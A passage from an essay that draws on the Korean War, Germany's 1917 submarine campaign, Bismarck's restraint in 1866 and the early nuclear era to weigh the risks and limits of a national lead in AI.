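Ovodenko finds from the officials' own papers that the warnings did worry them. Papers for the National Security Council barely mentioned Chinese intervention in early July but called it a "strong" possibility by late August. On 3 October the State Department's China office wrote that Zhou's threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff". But most senior officials still believed that China would stay out, or at most give the North Koreans more covert help.

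Many of them believed that Moscow controlled Chinese policy. Because the Soviet Union was visibly keeping its own forces out of the war, they inferred that it would keep China out too. They thought a Chinese attack would mean that Stalin had decided to risk a world war, and nothing else suggested that he had.

American leaders also expected China's leaders to judge the risks of intervening as they did. China had only just begun to build an air force, and American bombers could easily reach its industry. It had also missed the best time to intervene, when the UN troops were trapped around Busan. Acheson thought it would be "sheer madness" for China to intervene now. On 15 October, MacArthur told Truman on Wake Island that China could get no more than 50,000 to 60,000 men across the Yalu, the border river, and that the UN forces would slaughter them. Within four days, several Chinese divisions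 had crossed, part of a force of more than 300,000.

Finally, American leaders had no plans to attack China, said so repeatedly in public, and assumed that the Chinese could see this. But Truman had sent a fleet to the Taiwan Strait, American aircraft had hit places in Manchuria, apparently by accident, and several senior officers had called for a wider war. Truman repudiated the officers' statements and dismissed some of the officers, but the Chinese government saw the fleet and the bombs as better evidence of American intentions than the public assurances.

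A government with a long lead in AI could make the same mistake. It would know that it planned no attack, and that a strike on its data centres would be ruinous for a rival. It might then dismiss the rival's threat as a bluff when the rival intended to carry it out.

### Whether stopping would have kept China out

Historians disagree about how much the crossing mattered. In 1960 Allen Whiting argued that China entered the war reluctantly, to meet a threat to its border. Kim notes that until Chinese documents became available in the 1980s, almost all Western scholars believed China would have stayed out if the UN forces had stopped at the parallel. In 1994 Chen Jian used the new sources to argue that Mao Zedong, China's leader, wanted to advance revolution in Asia and at home, and was not merely reacting to American actions.

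Kim shows that Mao was eager to fight well before any American soldier crossed the 38th parallel. On 12 July he told a North Korean officer that 320,000 Chinese troops were ready. In August he told colleagues that the United States would threaten China if it won in Korea. The North was still on the offensive, and helping it win quickly could have steadied Mao's new government, which faced bank withdrawals, panic buying and rumours of its fall. But Stalin did not answer North Korea's requests for Chinese troops, and the opportunity passed.

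The evidence from October 1950 makes it hard to believe that Mao would have fought even if the Americans had not crossed the parallel. If he would have, crossing it did the United States little extra harm. After Inchon the Chinese leaders became much less willing to intervene. On 2 October Mao drafted a telegram promising Stalin troops, but most of his colleagues objected, so he did not send it and told Stalin that China had better wait. Two days later most of the party leadership still opposed intervention. On 8 October, the day after the Americans crossed, Mao ordered the troops to move, but on 12 October he told Stalin that China would stay out after all. The Politburo, the party's leading committee, reversed that decision the next day.

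Stueck reads some of this wavering as bargaining for Soviet aid, but still concludes that Mao would probably not have intervened on a large scale if the United States had stopped after restoring South Korea. This seems the better judgement, though it remains a guess because Mao never faced that choice. China's leaders were divided even as American troops advanced towards their border, and those who opposed war would have had a stronger case without that advance.

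Kim also suggests that each side misread the other. In his account, Chinese leaders expected the UN forces to halt at a line between Pyongyang and Wonsan once Chinese troops had entered Korea, which would have let China secure the north of the country without a battle.

The United States could have stopped at the narrow neck of the peninsula, well short of the Yalu. Chinese and UN troops first clashed in late October, a month before the main Chinese attack. Stueck argues that if MacArthur had dug in at the neck in November, the large battle would probably not have come until spring, leaving time for negotiation. Other historians think Mao was by then committed to attacking regardless of what the UN forces did. Truman's advisers shared MacArthur's goal of unifying Korea and feared that hesitation would embolden China, so nobody ordered him to halt.

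### The retreat and the return to a smaller aim

The Chinese attacked in force on 25 November along the Chongchon River, about 190 kilometres north of the parallel. UN forces suffered more than 11,000 casualties there in eight days. By Christmas they had left North Korea, and in early January 1951 they lost Seoul, about 50 kilometres south of the parallel. In six weeks they had retreated some 240 kilometres and lost all the ground they had gained by crossing the parallel.

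China then made the same error. In *Telegram from Zhou Enlai to Wu Xiuquan and Qiao Guanhua*, Zhou (1950) told his diplomats on 13 December that the 38th parallel no longer existed. Mao now wanted to drive the UN forces off the peninsula, and Stueck describes how he overrated what manpower and spirit could achieve against Western technology. The UN forces retook Seoul on 14 March and were back at the parallel by 6 April, according to The Korea Times (2019). The Chinese offensives of April and May then failed badly. Chinese sources put China's losses at 85,000 to 90,000 killed or wounded and 17,000 captured, against fewer than 16,000 UN casualties. Within a single year, North Korea, the United States and China had each tried and failed to settle Korea's future by force.

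Truman had gone back to his original aim soon after the Chinese attack, but MacArthur had not. Korean War Online recounts that in February MacArthur told reporters the UN should attack the Chinese on their own soil. Truman dismissed him in April for openly opposing government policy. The Joint Chiefs had a further reason to want him gone, since they were willing to let a field commander bomb Manchuria in some circumstances but did not trust MacArthur with that authority.

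A 1951 policy paper, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1951, Asia and the Pacific*, set out the reduced aims. The United States would seek a boundary no further south than the 38th parallel and a South Korea strong enough to defend itself. It would try to avoid fighting China outside Korea, particularly without its main allies.

Limited aims did not bring a quick peace. Armistice talks began in July 1951 and took two years, largely because the two sides could not agree on the return of prisoners of war. They signed on 27 July 1953, with the front still near the parallel. Arguably, the United States even stopped too soon the second time, because its forces might have advanced to the narrow neck in June 1951 and ended the war earlier on better terms.

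American forces had lost about 19,000 men killed, wounded, missing or captured before Inchon, and about 140,000 by the armistice. Crossing the border does not account for all of the later losses, since North Korea might have fought on even if the UN troops had stopped there. China's army entered the war only after the United States changed its aim, and it lost 183,000 soldiers, by The Korea Times' count.

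### Why a nuclear power accepted a draw

The United States had atomic bombs throughout the war, although its monopoly had ended in 1949. It settled for a draw mainly because it valued Korea less than Europe. A large commitment in Asia would have left Western Europe exposed, and Stalin understood this. Kim cites an August 1950 message in which Stalin told the Czechoslovak president that the fighting was exhausting the Americans and giving time to strengthen socialism in Europe.

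The bombs were also of limited use. Stueck, drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, explains that the United States had few of them and limited means of delivering them to Soviet territory. American planners did not think they could destroy the Soviet Union's capacity to make war, and they expected an all-out war to be long, extremely costly and uncertain in outcome. Many of the bombers would have had to fly from British bases that Soviet aircraft could attack. It was therefore reasonable for the British government to urge restraint and for the Americans to listen.

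Truman came closer to a wider war than this reasoning suggests. Just before he dismissed MacArthur, he ordered atomic bombs to Guam. Some Pentagon officials were also tired of confining the war to Korea. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, threatened to use nuclear weapons, and some writers credit those threats with ending the war. The Diplomat's *The Use and Misuse of History* (2024) argues instead that the threats were not a key factor in reopening the talks. It adds that nobody can tell whether a threat worked without knowing how the other side reached its decision.

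### Limited wars and the value of an AI lead

As in Korea, most states at war commit only part of their strength, for a particular purpose. Better technology therefore often does not decide the outcome, because the stronger side may stop fighting before it has won. Critics of "AGI realism", Aschenbrenner's name for the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead, use the war in Afghanistan to make this argument. The United States had an economy more than a thousand times as large as Afghanistan's and better weapons of every kind. It spent about $2.3 trillion on the war, but it withdrew in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power.

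An unrestrained American war might have succeeded, possibly for less money, but the political and human harm would have been enormous. The critics infer that technological superiority matters most in a total war, which the United States and China should be trying to avoid. A government that builds AI for such a war would signal that it means to attack, which might help cause the war. The critics would prefer that the government concentrate on plainly defensive systems and leave out capabilities that few conflicts require and that make AI harder to control.

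An advocate of a lead can reply that AI would reduce what it takes to win a war. The United States gave up in Afghanistan because winning would have taken more money, lives and patience than it was willing to give. If AI systems could do most of the fighting and intelligence work at a small fraction of the cost, even a half-hearted effort might be enough. The critics answer that economic growth from AI would already make wars easier to afford, much as a growing economic advantage helped the United States outlast the Soviet Union. They therefore accept that a lead is valuable and dispute only the need to pursue it at full speed.

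The reply is somewhat persuasive. The United States failed in Afghanistan to keep a friendly government in power, but a state that wanted only to disable a rival's data centres would not have to govern anyone, so Afghanistan is a weak example for that case. The argument from limited wars also applies only to leads that fall short of a decisive one.

The Korean case is harder for the advocate to answer. Truman held back largely because he feared what the Soviet Union might do elsewhere, and an easier way to defeat the Chinese army in Korea would not have removed that danger. An AI lead would remove such a danger only if it also took away the rival's power to retaliate. Making victory easier does not necessarily make a government safer, either. Truman enlarged his aims in September 1950 because he had come to believe, wrongly, that victory would be easy.

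## Germany, 1917: staking a war on one decisive weapon

Germany's leaders took a greater risk in January 1917 than Truman did in Korea, because they expected to lose a long war. Their enemies had more people, money and raw materials, and the British naval blockade was keeping out food. Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* cites a German health office count that attributed 730,000 deaths to the blockade over the whole war. The army saw no way to win on land, but the navy believed it could win at sea with submarines (U-boats).

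Under the laws of war at the time, a warship had to stop and search an unarmed merchant ship before sinking it, and had to make sure the crew was safe. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to ram or shoot. Unrestricted submarine warfare meant sinking every ship near Britain, including neutral ones, without warning. Germany had tried versions of it in 1915 and 1916 but retreated after attacks that killed Americans led to crises with Washington. At the end of 1916, U-boats were sinking about 400,000 tons of shipping a month even under the old rules, by the German navy's count.

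### Holtzendorff's forecast

Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the Admiralty Staff, wanted to drop the rules. On 22 December 1916 he sent Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, who commanded the army, a memorandum promising that an unrestricted campaign would force Britain to ask for peace within five months (Holtzendorff, 1916, *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*).

He began with the ships that supplied Britain, measured in gross tons (a unit of a ship's internal volume). Port records suggested that these included 6.75 million tons of British shipping, and Allied and neutral ships brought the total to about 10.75 million. He expected the U-boats to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months. He also expected fear to keep away two fifths of the 3 million tons of neutral shipping, or another 1.2 million. The combined loss of 4.2 million tons was 39 percent of the total. Five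 more months under the old rules would remove only about 18 percent.

Holtzendorff was much less exact about why a loss of 39 percent would make Britain surrender. The 1916 harvest had been poor across the world, so Britain would have to fetch wheat from as far away as Australia, which would tie up another 720,000 tons of shipping. He thought the British had neither the officials nor the discipline to ration bread. He expected panic to force them to surrender, provided that the campaign began without warning by 1 February, early enough to end the war before the next harvest.

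He acknowledged that war with the United States was serious enough that Germany should make every effort to avoid it, but he expected American entry to make little difference. He reasoned that American troops could not cross the Atlantic in large numbers without ships, that American money could not replace the ships that had been sunk, and that the United States would probably make peace once Britain had.

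### The meeting at Pless

Gay (2026), in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*, reprints a German parliamentary inquiry of 1920 and the memoirs of several people close to the decision. The most determined opponent among them was Karl Helfferich, the vice-chancellor. He objected that nobody could show what percentage of its shipping Britain needed. He argued that if the U-boat campaign brought the United States into the war, Americans could eat 10 percent less grain and send Britain enough to last three months. He also pointed out that 400,000 Allied soldiers at Salonika in Greece were getting supplies by sea despite the U-boats, so an American army could probably cross too.

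Helfferich telegraphed his criticisms to army headquarters at Pless, in Silesia, on 9 January, but the military leaders had agreed on the U-boat campaign among themselves the day before. They had also agreed to seek a new chancellor if Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg refused. When Bethmann arrived, an admiral told him that Kaiser Wilhelm II now thought the campaign unavoidable. Hindenburg and his deputy, Erich Ludendorff, said they could not take responsibility for the war on land without it. Bethmann considered resigning but decided this would divide the country without stopping the U-boats, so he gave way.

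President Woodrow Wilson was trying to bring the two sides to talks, as the German government had earlier urged. According to the inquiry, nobody at Pless discussed his efforts. On 28 January Bethmann learned that Wilson was ready to try again, and hoped for a few hours that he could still avoid war with America. By then the submarines had sailed, and he heard that most could not be reached.

Talks might well have failed. The inquiry judged that each side's terms required the complete defeat of the other. Germany's terms included security guarantees from Belgium or, failing those, the annexation of Liège. A German government willing to return to the borders of 1914 would have had less need of a decisive weapon, though its enemies might still have refused those terms.

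### Forecast and outcome

The U-boats sank more than Holtzendorff had promised. The monthly tonnage for the first half of 1917 comes from Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, and the figures for February to April match those in 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Submarine Warfare*. The tonnage covers British, Allied and neutral ships, some of which were not supplying Britain. The ship counts come from *Ships hit during WWI* and include ships that survived an attack.

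| 1917 | Tons sunk | Ships hit | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 328,391 | 222 | U-boats still follow the old rules |
| February | 520,412 | 328 | Unrestricted campaign begins; United States breaks off relations |
| March | 564,497 | 413 | Revolution in Russia |
| April | 860,334 | 516 | United States declares war |
| May | 616,316 | 412 | Britain starts ocean convoys |
| June | 696,725 | 435 | Holtzendorff's five months end |

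From February to June, shipping losses totaled about 3.26 million tons, 9 percent above the forecast. In April Admiral John Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, told the American admiral William Sims that Germany would win unless the losses stopped, and that he saw no way to stop them. Judged by tonnage that month, the campaign seemed to be working.

But Britain did not ask for peace in July or August. The number of ships hit fell to 311 in July, 243 in August and 174 in November, then rose to 213 in December. The U-boats had hit 224 ships in December 1916, under the old rules. By the autumn of 1917, Germany was hitting no more ships than before and was also at war with the United States.

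### How Britain adapted

Convoys, groups of merchant ships sailing under escort, caused much of the fall. A convoy is not much easier to find in the open ocean than a single ship, so most convoys passed unseen, and a submarine that did find one had to face warships. Holtzendorff had considered this defence but dismissed it because he thought merchant captains could not keep formation, ports would clog up, and a crowd of ships would give the U-boats more targets.

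The British Admiralty shared some of these doubts and resisted convoys until the spring, when the U-boats' success helped to change its mind. Roads to the Great War (2014) quotes the shipping historian Ernest Fayle, who wrote that the losses of late April greatly strengthened the advocates of convoys. Herwig reports that U-boats sank only 393 of 95,000 convoyed ships, about 0.4 percent. Chemins de mémoire's *1917*, a French government history page, puts the loss rate at 0.2 percent for ships in convoy and 7 percent for ships sailing unescorted. The Germans also adapted. A US Navy report for December 1917, published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, found that convoys had cut losses mainly in the approaches off Cornwall and Ireland, while U-boats were hunting close to shore by day.

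Britain also reduced its need for shipping. Herwig describes how the government made farmers plough up about a million acres of grassland in 1917 and as much again in 1918. Bakers mixed other flours into bread, which saved about 13 weeks' worth of wheat flour. Officials gave grain priority over less urgent cargoes, and four ships could carry a day's supply. The government put off building houses to secure timber for the coal mines, whose collapse the Germans had predicted. Such changes eventually freed 6.7 million tons of shipping, more than twice what Holtzendorff had expected the U-boats to sink in five months.

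Holtzendorff's calculations assumed that British habits would stay the same and only the number of ships would change. He consulted bankers, grain merchants and a professor of economics, but the inquiry complained that most of his experts already favoured the campaign and that none specialised in shipping. Even opponents such as Helfferich argued largely over the admiral's statistics. This focus made it easy to overlook how few submarines Germany had. A 1914 naval study had estimated that at least 222 were needed, but Germany began the campaign with 111, of which only about 32 were on patrol around Britain at any one time.

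### The last chance and the Americans

Holtzendorff called the poor harvest an opportunity that would not return. Helfferich used the admiral's own reasoning about grain to argue that Germany could wait to see what became of Wilson's efforts. British grain imports were always low in January and February, he said, so Britain's stocks would shrink in the meantime and a campaign that began a little later would work faster.

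Later events made Germany's haste look worse. The Russian tsar fell in March, and Russia left the war within a year. Britain was also running short of dollars. The inquiry noted that the Federal Reserve Board, the American banking authority, had warned banks against British securities late in 1916. Had Germany waited, Russia might have been out of the war and Britain unable to pay for American supplies. Germany's leaders could not have foreseen the revolution, but they could have asked what would happen if Britain was still fighting in August. The inquiry found that they had not examined this properly. Some advocates of an American lead in AI also argue that it must be seized within a short window, and they too need to say what would happen if rivals were still competing when it closed.

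The military leaders expected American entry and accepted the danger. An annotated edition of Holtzendorff's memorandum, *Chief of the Admiralty Staff Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff*, quotes Hindenburg on the eve of the decision: "The situation cannot get any worse." The United States declared war on 6 April, after U-boats sank American ships and Britain revealed a German offer of alliance to Mexico.

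Holtzendorff was right that the American army would be slow to arrive. Herwig puts its strength in France at 225,000 men by the end of 1917. But by the summer of 1918, 10,000 were landing every day. Almost half the troops that the US Navy escorted to France crossed in 18 large German liners that had been stuck in American ports since the war began. Holtzendorff had arranged for the crews to damage such ships and assumed that this would keep most of them out of use for the first months. He could treat American help as negligible only because he expected the war to be over before it came, and that expectation rested on his forecast for Britain.

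A gamble can make sense for a country that would otherwise surely lose. Germany acted much like the desperate laggard in Stafford and colleagues' race model, except that the laggard knows the odds. Germany's leaders overestimated their chance of success and probably underestimated how long they could hold out without the gamble.

### Prussia in 1866

Half a century earlier, Prussia had gained by stopping after a victory. In 1866 it fought Austria for leadership of the German states, and on 3 July it routed the main Austrian army at Königgrätz. King Wilhelm I, the Kaiser's grandfather, wanted to take Austrian land, and many of his officers wanted to march into Vienna. Otto von Bismarck, his chief minister, opposed both and got his way after a bitter quarrel. Austria paid an indemnity, withdrew from German affairs and gave up Venetia, which went to Prussia's ally Italy, but Prussia annexed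 none of Austria's own provinces.

Bismarck had pressing reasons to end the war with Austria quickly. Napoleon III of France had offered to mediate and might have sent troops to the Rhine, and cholera was spreading through the Prussian army. In his memoirs, written decades later when events had made him look wise, Bismarck stressed that Prussia would one day need Austria's friendship and should not leave it wanting revenge.

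Prussia benefited from its leniency in July 1870, when it went to war with France. Austria had discussed an alliance with France, and some of its leaders wanted to reverse the result of 1866. But Austria stayed neutral, so Prussia and its German allies could send nearly their whole strength west. Leniency was only one reason for Austria's neutrality. Hungarian politicians opposed a war for influence in Germany, Russia might have attacked if Austria had moved, and the first German victories came within weeks. But if Prussia had taken part of Bohemia, the Austrians who wanted war would have had lost territory to fight for. In 1879 the two former enemies signed an alliance.

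Bismarck did not show this restraint to everyone. Prussia annexed Hanover, Hesse-Kassel, Nassau and the city of Frankfurt in 1866, and none of them was strong enough to take revenge. In 1871 the new German Empire took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France, which remained hostile and later allied with Russia. When Bismarck spared Austria, he already had what he wanted from it, another great power might have intervened, and Austria would still be a great power after the peace.

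### Unconditional surrender and the Gulf War

The Second World War is a counterexample. At Casablanca in January 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only the unconditional surrender of Germany, Italy and Japan. In 1918 the Allies had granted an armistice before their armies reached Germany, and German nationalists later claimed that politicians had betrayed an undefeated army. Roosevelt wanted to prevent a similar claim after this war and to reassure Stalin that the Western Allies would not make a separate peace.

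The settlement that followed has lasted. The Allies occupied Germany and Japan, removed their governments and disarmed them. West Germany and Japan became democracies and allies of the United States, and neither has fought its former enemies since. A negotiated peace that left the Nazi government or its army in place would have been very dangerous, though the demand for unconditional surrender may have prolonged the war, as critics have long argued, by discouraging German officers from overthrowing Hitler and helping Nazi propaganda. The victory also left the Soviet Union in control of eastern Germany and much of eastern Europe, so the settlement was good for only some of those it covered.

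Even here the Allies made a concession by letting Japan keep its emperor under the authority of the American commander, which made surrender and occupation easier. They also had advantages that Germany lacked in 1917. No neutral great power was left to rescue their enemies, and they had the troops and money to govern the defeated countries and help rebuild them. Germany and Japan, unlike a nuclear power, also could not destroy the victors' cities as a last act.

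The Gulf War of 1991 shows that a war fought for a limited aim can leave issues unsettled. Iraq, under Saddam Hussein, had seized Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition drove out the Iraqi army after six weeks of bombing and about 100 hours of ground fighting. President George H. W. Bush then halted the offensive. The United Nations had authorised the coalition to free Kuwait, and its Arab members had not joined to overthrow an Arab government.

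Kuwait has been independent ever since, so the war achieved its stated purpose. But Saddam remained in power and crushed uprisings by Shia and Kurdish Iraqis within weeks, killing tens of thousands of people. For 12 years the United States and its allies enforced sanctions, patrolled Iraqi airspace, occasionally bombed Iraq and quarrelled with Saddam over weapons inspections. In 2003 a new American administration invaded Iraq and overthrew him.

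That invasion makes it harder to call the 1991 decision a mistake. American forces reached Baghdad in three weeks, did not find the stockpiles of banned weapons that had been the main public reason for the war, and then fought an insurgency for years. About 150 Americans died in combat in 1991, and about 3,500 between 2003 and 2011. Well over 100,000 Iraqis died in the later war. An advance on Baghdad in 1991 might have gone better, since the coalition was larger and many Iraqis were already in revolt, but it might also have started the same insurgency 12 years earlier.

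### When limited aims pay

These wars suggest that limited aims help when a powerful outsider might still join the losing side, as China did in Korea and the United States did in 1917. Such aims help more if the loser will remain powerful and its government can accept the terms. Austria's rulers could accept losing their place in Germany. Saddam accepted the ceasefire terms but resisted the inspections that came with them, and his enemies had to keep forces nearby for as long as he ruled. The wars do not show that the moderate side generally does better.

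The case for total victory is stronger when the enemy's government is itself the danger and would break any agreement it signed. But the winner must be able to finish the war without unbearable losses and govern the country afterwards. The Allies could do both in 1945. In 2003 the United States could easily defeat Iraq but was badly prepared to govern it. A government may also be wrong about which kind of enemy it faces, and fear makes it likely to assume the worst.

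People who write about overreach usually start from disasters, which also creates a selection problem, because whether a gamble is called overreach depends on how it turned out. In May 1940 Germany sent most of its tanks through the Ardennes forest, a plan that many of its own generals thought reckless, and France fell in six weeks. If the French had caught the columns on the narrow roads, the plan would now be a standard example of a country staking too much on one attack. Bismarck's successful war of 1866 was also a gamble, since many observers expected Austria to win.

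There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because a war prevented by restraint leaves no battle to study and often no proof that anyone came close to fighting. The records of a single decision can also mislead. Helfferich's warnings are famous because they came true, and he published his account after the defeat. If Britain had asked for peace in July 1917, historians might quote the same telegram as an example of civilian timidity.

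A fairer test would start with every war in which the winning side could have either stopped or gone on, and would record the choice before looking at the result. Even then, a simple count would make going on look safer than it is, because leaders tend to go on when they expect little resistance and stop when they expect a lot.

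## The atomic bomb and the missile gap: a mistaken race and a monopoly that did not last

Germany's leaders in 1917 misjudged what their weapon could do. The scientists who urged the United States to build the atomic bomb were right about the weapon but wrongly feared that Nazi Germany would get it first. Germany gave up the attempt before the American project was fully under way. The United States then held a monopoly on the bomb for four years. In the late 1950s it raced again, to close a missile gap that did not exist.

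### The fear of a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, it releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. In August 1939 the physicists Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, in a letter Einstein signed, that this might lead to bombs. They suggested that a single bomb, carried by boat, could destroy a whole port (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). They also gave two reasons to worry about Germany. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments (Einstein, 1939).

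This was thin evidence, but Germany did have a programme. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) describes how the German army took over uranium research within days of the outbreak of war and brought in Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists in the world. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, and in October Roosevelt approved a full American effort, which became the Manhattan Project. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran its Chicago laboratory, warned that German bombs might fall in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence from Germany and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans and had started earlier.

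The German programme was already shrinking. In January 1941 a faulty measurement had convinced its scientists that graphite would not work in a reactor, which left them dependent on scarce heavy water. Reed recounts that once the army was stuck outside Moscow, officials would support the work only if it was certain to have a use in the foreseeable future. In December 1941 the army decided to cut its funding for the project and hand it back to a civilian council. Heisenberg met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, in June 1942, but according to *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* the meeting only confirmed the earlier decision. The Germans kept working on a small reactor but had not achieved a chain reaction by the end of the war.

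Writers disagree about the scientists' motives. The Federation of American Scientists claims that they quietly agreed to play down the bomb so that they would not have to give one to Hitler. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, claims only that Heisenberg thought a bomb would take too long and was relieved to be spared the choice. The cost, the war in Russia and the graphite error are enough to explain the decision without a secret agreement.

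### Why the work continued

British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that Germany was not close to a bomb, and the Federation of American Scientists dates the discovery to that summer. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, would not rely on this conclusion. He wrote in January 1944 that the evidence was indirect and negative, and that he could not treat it as final while other explanations remained possible. His reply was reasonable at the time, because failing to find a secret project does not prove that there is none, but it also meant that hardly any evidence could have stopped the work.

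Samuel Goudsmit led a team of scientists who followed the Allied armies into Europe. In November 1944, after studying captured papers, he concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The German army had lost interest in a bomb almost three years earlier.

Only one scientist, Rotblat, is known to have left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because of this news. He explains in *Rotblat Account* that he had joined to deter Hitler, so he no longer had a reason to be there. The intelligence chief told him not to discuss why he was leaving. Rotblat found that the colleagues who shared his concerns had mostly stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

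This account of Rotblat's departure may be too simple. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports a biographer's argument that the British partly pushed Rotblat out because he was still a Polish citizen and Groves disliked having foreigners on the project who might take its secrets home. Rotblat also remembered Groves saying in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He published this recollection four decades later, and he had stayed on the project for another eight or nine months after hearing the remark. Whatever Groves said, the project could continue without the German threat, because by 1945 it had a new target in Japan, a large workforce and a nearly finished weapon.

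### Safety decisions made in haste

The fear of Germany also affected how much risk the scientists accepted. In the autumn of 1942 a labour dispute delayed the site outside Chicago where they planned to build the first reactor, so Compton let Enrico Fermi build it in the city, under the stands of a disused football ground. Compton did not ask the university's president for permission because he expected that the president would have to refuse. The reactor had no radiation shield and no cooling system. Fermi had calculated that he could control it, and he did so on 2 December.

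Edward Teller had raised a more alarming possibility that summer, according to an interview with Hans Bethe in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller asked a small group of physicists whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be the director of Los Alamos, was worried enough to go to Compton. Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". The physicist Emil Konopinski later did more thorough calculations.

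The calculations compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. A 1946 report by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin found that losses always exceeded gains, even under pessimistic assumptions, so the reaction would die out. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the report's one "disquieting" result, that the ratio of losses to gains falls to only about 1.6 as the air gets hotter. But Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes its finding that only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could produce such temperatures. The report also recommended more research, because the argument was complicated and experiments had not confirmed all of it.

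Compton reportedly said in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) could not see how any calculation had produced such a number, since the 1946 report contains no probability. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up and that it was far too high. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, about nine times smaller.) The physics was sound and the scientists had not skipped a safety check to save time, but they had no agreed limit on the risk and nobody outside the project to judge it. If Compton's figure is authentic, one scientist had privately decided what chance of ending human life was acceptable to win a war.

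Later calculations were sometimes wrong. In March 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would stay inert. Fallout sickened Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died.

### A monopoly with few bombs

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing more than 100,000 people. Japan surrendered within a week of the second bombing, though historians dispute how much the bombs and the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August each contributed. The United States was now the only nuclear power, but it had very few weapons. The stockpile figures below come from records the American government has since declassified.

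| Year | American bombs | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Stalin orders an all-out Soviet bomb programme |
| 1946 | 9 | The United States proposes international control |
| 1947 | 13 | Talks on control remain deadlocked |
| 1948 | 50 | The Soviet Union blockades West Berlin |
| 1949 | 170 | The blockade ends; the Soviet Union tests a bomb |
| 1950 | 299 | Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb; the Korean War begins |

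Even these numbers overstate what the United States could have done at short notice. In mid-1948 the bombs were stored as parts, and 39 men needed about two days to assemble one. Only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

Truman's government first tried to turn the monopoly into a permanent system of international control. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect all countries. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

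The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with all bombs banned and destroyed first and controls later. Neither side could safely accept the other's order. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs, while the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether others were secretly building them. The American plan passed a UN commission at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but was never put into effect. Stalin had ordered his crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, so he may never have intended to accept any plan that would have ended it.

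The monopoly also failed to prevent a Soviet challenge in Europe. In June 1948 Stalin cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent about 60 bombers to Britain. They were of the type used against Japan, but none could carry an atomic bomb. The Americans and British supplied the city by air for 11 months until Stalin lifted the blockade. He was willing to start a crisis with the only nuclear power, but he did not risk war by shooting down the transport aircraft. The bomb may have contributed to that caution, though he had enough reason to avoid war with the United States anyway.

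### The debate on preventive war

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Groves argued in early 1946 that a realistic country would destroy any untrustworthy state's capacity to make atomic weapons before that state became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leading opponent of nuclear weapons, suggested more than once that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The argument was that war seemed likely sooner or later and would be far worse once both sides had the bomb.

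In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied what an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would achieve. The existing plan called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 cities. The committee estimated that this would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender and would not stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. American intelligence also knew little about where the Soviet nuclear plants were.

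The other objection to preventive war was moral. NSC 68, a major policy paper of April 1950, called a surprise attack repugnant to many Americans as well as unlikely to succeed. When the navy secretary and a senior air force general spoke in favour of preventive war that summer, the government disowned the secretary's remarks and suspended the general. On 1 September Truman told the public that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

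It is hard to say which objection mattered more, because the United States never had the means to win such a war without heavy losses. If it had been able to disarm the Soviet Union without losing Western Europe, the moral objection would have been tested more severely. People who expect a country with a decisive lead in AI to stop every other programme by force assume that its leaders would have the means to do so without heavy losses and be willing to use them.

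### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, years earlier than American officials had expected. Groves had thought that the Soviets might need 20 years, and a CIA paper written three weeks after the test still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviets detailed information from Los Alamos, and their first bomb closely followed the design of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The historian David Holloway estimates that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, so even perfect secrecy might have extended the American monopoly by only two or three years.

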